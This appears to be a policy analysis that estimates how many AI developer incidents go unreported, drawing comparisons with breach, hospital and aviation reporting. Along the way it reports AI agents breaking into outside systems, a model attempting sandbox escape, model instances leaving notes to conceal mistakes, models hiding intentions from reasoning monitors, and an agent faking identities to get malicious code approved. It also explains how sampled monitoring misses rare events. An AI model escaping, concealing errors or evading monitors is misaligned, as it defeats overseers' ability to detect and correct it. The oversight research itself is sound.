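Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 is unusual because it came from a systematic search. After the Hugging Face hack, the company reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, described the result at the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). In three cases, a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and models had got into real organisations' systems as though those systems were part of the test. Anthropic notified the organisations but did not name them publicly.

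The review provides both a count of incidents and a count of tests:

141,000 ÷ 3 = 47,000 tests per incident

This incident rate covers one company's cybersecurity tests and cannot be applied to training runs or to agents doing everyday work. It also depends on what the reviewers recognised as an incident. It is more useful as evidence about detection. The three break-ins were already in Anthropic's logs, but the company apparently found them only because another company's accident prompted it to look. Before the review, Anthropic could not have reported them even if it had been determined to report everything.

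The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases were also related, because all three involved Irregular, a startup that runs security tests for AI developers. They could be counted as seven incidents by hacked organisation (three for Anthropic, one for Meta and three for Google), three by developer, or one by testing company. Australia's regulator had the same counting problem with the PageUp breach.

### What the public can read

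Developers also publish information voluntarily or under disclosure rules, mainly in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests at release, and risk reports, which assess the dangers of a company's models more broadly. SB 53 now makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any third parties, and can do so in a system card. The law does not require these documents to list every incident.

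Some reports still contain frank admissions. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists sections about internal lapses. One is about unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Another is about Anthropic training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. Outsiders would probably not have noticed either lapse.

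Such admissions show that a company disclosed something it could have kept to itself, but they are little help in estimating how much it left out. They are also a risky basis for comparing companies. A developer that publishes ten lapses may have worse practices than one that publishes none, or it may only look harder for lapses and record more of them.

Public databases collect incidents from many developers. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions based on published reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents by scanning news articles. Both are useful for studying what kinds of harm occur. But they share a weakness with the private lists of American data breaches when used to estimate hidden incidents, because an event enters them only after somebody has made it public. A database that dated incidents by their first news report would place the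 German website, the Gemini hacks and the Australian portal in September 2026, although the first two happened in May and the third in June.

### What reviewers with private access found

Independent reviewers can sometimes see information that the public cannot. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It also ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

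METR's October 2026 review, which covered the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, reached a different result. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

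This is good evidence that private records can change an informed assessment. In METR's judgement, someone who had read only the public version would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for withholding the examples, rather than doing so to look better, since details of how monitoring failed could help someone evade it.

The review cannot provide a reporting rate, which requires the total number of incidents as well as the number disclosed. Suppose a company publishes four examples of monitoring failures and shows reviewers six more. It has published 40% of its recorded failures if those ten are the only ones, but 0.4% if it has recorded 1,000. The reviewers' opinion of the monitoring could be the same in both cases.

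Even complete records would leave out failures that the company never detected, and weak monitoring leaves more of them undetected. The company also controls how much reviewers see. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the OpenAI hack covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigators could describe in detail how about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, but they could not count earlier incidents that OpenAI might have missed or left unreported.

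## Whether the breach record can be applied to AI developers

About 65% to 90% of the serious data breaches and ransomware incidents that organisations detect seem to stay hidden when reporting is voluntary. Applying that range to AI developers uses breached organisations as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate something about a new one. This is reasonable if a hacker steals customer records from an AI developer, because that is an ordinary data breach, but it is much harder to justify if a model misleads the people testing it.

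### The case for using it

Proposals for AI incident reporting usually begin with who holds the evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that making AI safer depends on knowing when and how it fails, especially since the capabilities of frontier systems are often unpredictable. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which almost all the early signs of most kinds of AI incident are visible only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. Developers can't tell whether an event has caused harm outside the company, and the people who could tell don't know it happened.

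Disclosure also has drawbacks for developers, as it does for breached companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that taking serious concerns to a government body could increase a developer's legal, regulatory and reputational risks. Arnold and Llerena add that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Developers may also worry about revealing trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about intellectual property has led to under-reporting.

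The closest match to a concealed breach is the German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May 2026 and used to coordinate with each other. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the open web, and that OpenAI had known about the incident without disclosing it. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (Reuters, 2026) says the company had kept it secret for weeks during the fallout from the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). Amir and colleagues would have classed this as a withheld attack, since OpenAI knew about it and stayed silent until outsiders exposed it.

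Some proposals borrow directly from cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive describes a draft Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. The GDPR also sets a 72-hour limit, and the SEC a four-business-day one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says frontier developers can learn from cybersecurity because its threat intelligence is more mature.

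These arguments make it likely that developers leave some incidents out, but they don't show that developers leave out the same share as breached companies. Organisations with similar motives can have very different reporting rates. In the Dutch ransomware lists, for example, large companies were about three times as likely as small ones to tell the police. Evidence from American states also weakens the point about lawsuits, because giving customers a right to sue made no clear difference to the number of breaches reported there.

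### The case against using it

Calculating a reporting rate requires a definition of what should be reported, and people disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that laws, databases and researchers define the term inconsistently, which limits how far their records can be compared. The OECD still called "AI incident" an emerging term in 2024.

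The available cases are also a poor sample. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) analysed 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from rules or instructions. They say their data cannot show how common such behaviour is, because the data include only departures that someone observed and disclosed. OpenAI similarly warned that its own reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

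Fields other than cybersecurity could also serve as models. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends reporting duties based on aviation and nuclear safety, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, draws on healthcare and transport. Applying a reporting rate from any of these fields to AI developers would need its own justification.

Finally, AI developers have a reason to publish their models' bad behaviour, because doing so can count as safety research. A breached retailer gains little by publishing its security failures. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs in which it could not complete its task without escaping. But a developer that is open about planned tests may still keep quiet about an accident that affected another company.

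### How each difference affects the hidden share

Breach statistics cover thousands of organisations, so unusually open and unusually secretive ones partly cancel out. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so each company's policy has a large effect on the overall figure. This makes any estimate less certain without biasing it up or down. The hidden share might be slightly lower among these developers because they are large, and larger companies were more willing to report ransomware.

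Developers seem to differ in how they handle and report incidents. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared their practices, OpenAI described formal incident-response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The institute found no information about a reporting framework for serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though the company may have an unpublished one. Similarly, every incident that Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute to a named developer involves OpenAI or Anthropic, apart from simulations that tested several companies' models. Their list excludes incidents known only from the press, so companies that publish detailed reports account for more of it.

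Outsiders can bring a data breach to light, such as a customer who notices fraud, a bank that traces stolen cards or a criminal who sells the data. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test, there may be no outside witness. Incidents that stay inside the company are therefore considerably more likely to remain hidden.

People outside the developer can observe incidents that reach the internet. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website on a single day in June. The agents sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive, which kept copies that anyone could read. If they had contacted the website directly, the evidence might have existed only in the department's logs.

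But witnesses may not know whose model they have seen. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", a clue that they came from OpenAI. The same archive held 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives, 13 of which carried attack code, and Cable and colleagues could not confidently attribute those to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes another case from October 2026 in which both the model and its operator are unknown. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists attribution as a separate filter between an incident and a public database. The breach formula has no such step, since a breached company can usually be identified from its data.

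The organisation running the model may not be its developer either. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI disclosed these events itself, as Hugging Face had done. A count based only on developers' reports could miss such a case even if every developer reported everything it knew.

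AI incidents are less clearly defined than data breaches. States disagree about which personal data their breach laws cover, but they broadly agree that a breach involves an unauthorised person obtaining it. AI developers have more room to decide that an event does not count as an incident, which probably raises the share of incidents that stay hidden. Changing the definition can also change that share, even if developers disclose the same events.

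Mills reports, citing unnamed sources, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. The episodes included failed attempts to get around safeguards and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm. The share of incidents that are hidden therefore depends on which episodes count as incidents. Suppose 20 incidents are public. The hidden share is 99.9% if 20,000 episodes count, but 20% if only 25 are serious enough to count.

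The number of incidents also depends on the unit of counting, as it did for the PageUp breach. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents in July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. These could count as 19 incidents, 10 or one, depending on whether the unit is the action, the run or the whole evaluation.

**Detection.** A developer looking for misbehaviour has to recognise that an authorised system is doing something it should not. This probably makes misbehaviour harder to detect than many intrusions, and much harder to detect than ransomware. The difficulty raises the share of all incidents that stay hidden but has no direct effect on the share of detected incidents that developers withhold.

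Monitoring is also incomplete. During training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances of the model wrote notes telling later instances to conceal mistakes. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a monitor that checked 20% of samples caught this six weeks later. If such a monitor recognises every case it sees, and a behaviour occurs in k randomly distributed samples, then:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.8^k

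The chance that sampling finds the behaviour is 20% if it occurs once, 49% if it occurs three times and 89% if it occurs ten times. Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated behaviour than isolated events, but a single event can be serious.

Efforts to correct a model can make its misbehaviour even harder to detect. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their visible reasoning. The models hid their intentions and kept misbehaving.

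Developers do have one advantage over breached companies, because they can keep detailed logs of what their models do and search them later. But these searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's review of its test logs initially found three break-ins and missed a fourth. If all four were in the original 141,000 logs, the rate was about one incident per 35,000 tests, not one per 47,000. OpenAI has said its own review of "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months.

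These reviews could distort a future before-and-after comparison. New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, when OpenAI may still be finding incidents from 2026. If reports rise that year, part of the rise could come from the search through old logs, so a rise factor could overstate the law's effect.

It can also be unclear when a developer has detected an incident. An internal team at OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face hack, but escalating it did not lead to an adequate response. The case belongs in the denominator of a reporting rate if the team's knowledge counts as the company's, but it may not if detection requires a decision by senior managers.

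Employees who speak out can lower the share of incidents that stay hidden. They are the most likely to reveal internal incidents that outsiders such as customers and banks would never see, like the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system.

Employees of breached companies can talk too, so leaks lower the hidden share for AI relative to breaches only if AI employees are more willing to talk. Leaks also tend to be imprecise. Mills's sources revealed a large backlog but did not identify most of the episodes in it, so nobody could add those episodes to a list of incidents.

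### Security incidents and model behaviour

These differences matter much less for some kinds of incident than for others. For each kind, the table shows who outside the developer might notice it and which breach evidence is most comparable.

| Incident at an AI developer | Possible outside witnesses | Closest breach evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' personal data | Customers, banks, criminals | State breach laws and Australia's scheme, which apply almost directly |
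| Ransomware | The gang, incident-response companies | Hive's victims and the Dutch lists |
| Theft of model weights or trade secrets | The thief, possibly an intelligence agency | Attacks withheld from investors, a loose match |
| A model enters another organisation's systems | The other organisation, researchers who search the web | Intrusions exposed by outsiders, a partial match |
| A model deceives its developer internally | Usually nobody | None |

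An AI developer hit by ransomware or theft of personal data is like any other company that suffers a cyberattack. Every state already requires notification when personal data is stolen. For ransomware, 65% to 90% is a reasonable starting estimate of the share of incidents that stay hidden. That range is less suitable for stolen model weights, because it comes mostly from incidents with more potential witnesses. The hidden share for weight theft is probably near the top of the range or above it.

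When a model breaks into another organisation, that organisation may detect the attack, as Hugging Face did. The developer then has less control over whether the incident becomes public, although it may be the only party able to identify the model responsible. The breach record helps explain the developer's incentives here, but it doesn't provide a reporting rate that can be applied to AI developers.

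Internal deception is too different from a breach for the breach range to be used for it. The lack of witnesses and of an agreed definition suggests that a large share stays hidden, while developers' habit of publishing test results suggests a smaller share. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Why breach data leave out near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Breach laws generally don't cover near misses because the duty to notify begins only once someone has obtained personal data. Bisogni and colleagues compared the state laws and found that only three defined a breach to include gaining access to data as well as acquiring it. If an intruder gets into a server but takes nothing, most of the laws require no notice. The thresholds in Australia's scheme and the SEC's rule also exclude most near misses.

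Near misses are therefore mostly absent from the counts before and after reporting became compulsory. Australia's sevenfold rise doesn't directly show how many intrusions organisations stopped in time, or what share of those they would have reported. The incentives to report near misses are also mixed. A company may be more willing to disclose a near miss because it is less embarrassing than a harmful incident, but silence is also easier because there are no victims to notify and the near miss is unlikely to come out.

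This gap matters more for AI, because many of the most informative incidents so far have caused little harm. In the most serious case in AISI's tests, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, which prevented the harm but did not make the agent's behaviour any less worrying.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also includes "near harm". Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that "did or could have caused harm". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a reporting hub that would use the OECD's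 separate category of "AI hazard" for situations likely to cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems.

AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The conditions were unusual, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. This rate can't show what share of similar events developers disclose, but a developer's record would be much easier to interpret if it published both the number of runs with unsanctioned actions and the total number of runs for its own tests.

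### What five disclosed incidents could mean

A worked example shows how little a small count reveals, even if the breach rates did apply. Suppose frontier developers together disclose five incidents of a clearly defined kind in one year. The estimated total is the number disclosed divided by the reporting rate:

5 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 42

5 ÷ 0.20 = 25

5 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 8

The 12% is the Australian estimate that assumes half compliance and discounts half of the extra reports. The 20% comes from Hive's victims. The 62% is the upper limit for American breaches in 2015. Most states already required notification then, so the lowest estimate, eight, is probably too low for a voluntary regime.

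Chance adds more uncertainty. If disclosed incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A count of five is then compatible with any average from about 1.6 to 11.7 a year, using a 95% interval. With an average of 1.6, 2.5% of years would have five or more disclosed incidents, and with an average of 11.7, the same share would have five or fewer. The next table divides those averages by the same reporting rates.

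| Reporting rate | Estimate from five disclosures | Low yearly average | High yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 42 | 14 | 97 |
| 20% | 25 | 8 | 58 |
| 62% | 8 | 3 | 19 |

So the yearly average of all incidents could be anywhere from about three to 97. Even this range is too narrow, because AI incidents are not independent. The break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all involved the same testing company, so one faulty test environment could cause several incidents in one year and none in the next.

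One developer's habits could also largely determine how many incidents are disclosed. Suppose five developers have eight incidents each. One discloses four, and the other four developers together disclose one, for an overall reporting rate of 12.5%. With the same 40 incidents, the expected number of disclosures would fall from five to about one if the open developer became as secretive as the others, and would rise to 20 if the others became as open as it is.

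Applying the average rate to individual companies would be worse, because it would make the most candid company appear by far the most dangerous. Dividing the open developer's four disclosures by 12.5% gives 32 incidents, four times the true number. The same calculation gives the other four developers eight incidents in total, when they had 32.

### Whether medicine or aviation fits better

Medicine has an estimate of how many incidents go unrecorded, which cybersecurity lacks, because outside reviewers have counted harmful events independently of hospitals' own reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that an earlier study had identified among hospitalised Medicare patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that half were missing from the hospitals' incident-reporting and other surveillance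 systems. TechTarget puts the exact share at 49% for events in October 2018, compared with 86% in a 2012 report.

In many cases, staff had not counted the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals often used narrow definitions. This supports the concern that a loosely defined AI incident may go unrecorded, so that no one considers whether to report it.

Few of the recorded events went any further. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside authority, and they reported five. They volunteered reports of seven of the other 79, or 9%. If the 94 are representative, the share of all harm events that reached an outside authority was roughly:

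51% × 12 ÷ 94 ≈ 7%

The one-third compliance rate is imprecise because it rests on only 15 events, but it suggests that assuming 50% compliance with a reporting duty is not too pessimistic. The 9% voluntary reporting rate is also below the range for breaches, but the events hospitals did not have to report were probably milder.

These figures concern actual harm, so they are no better than breach data for estimating near misses. They are more useful as a model for how to measure incidents. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of a developer's logs, apply a fixed definition of an incident, and check how many of the incidents they found appeared in the developer's own incident records and in its reports to the government. The reviewers would still miss anything the developer had failed to log.

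For near misses, aviation's reporting system is a closer match than breach notification. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends learning from EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and follows a "just culture", under which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. A similar system could help employees of AI developers report events that embarrassed their employer but harmed nobody.

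The regulation does not show what share of near misses people report, so it cannot replace the breach figures in the calculation above. Even a reliable reporting rate from aviation would probably be too high for AI. When two aircraft almost collide, two crews and often an air traffic controller may notice, whereas the only evidence of a near miss inside an AI company may be a log that nobody has read.
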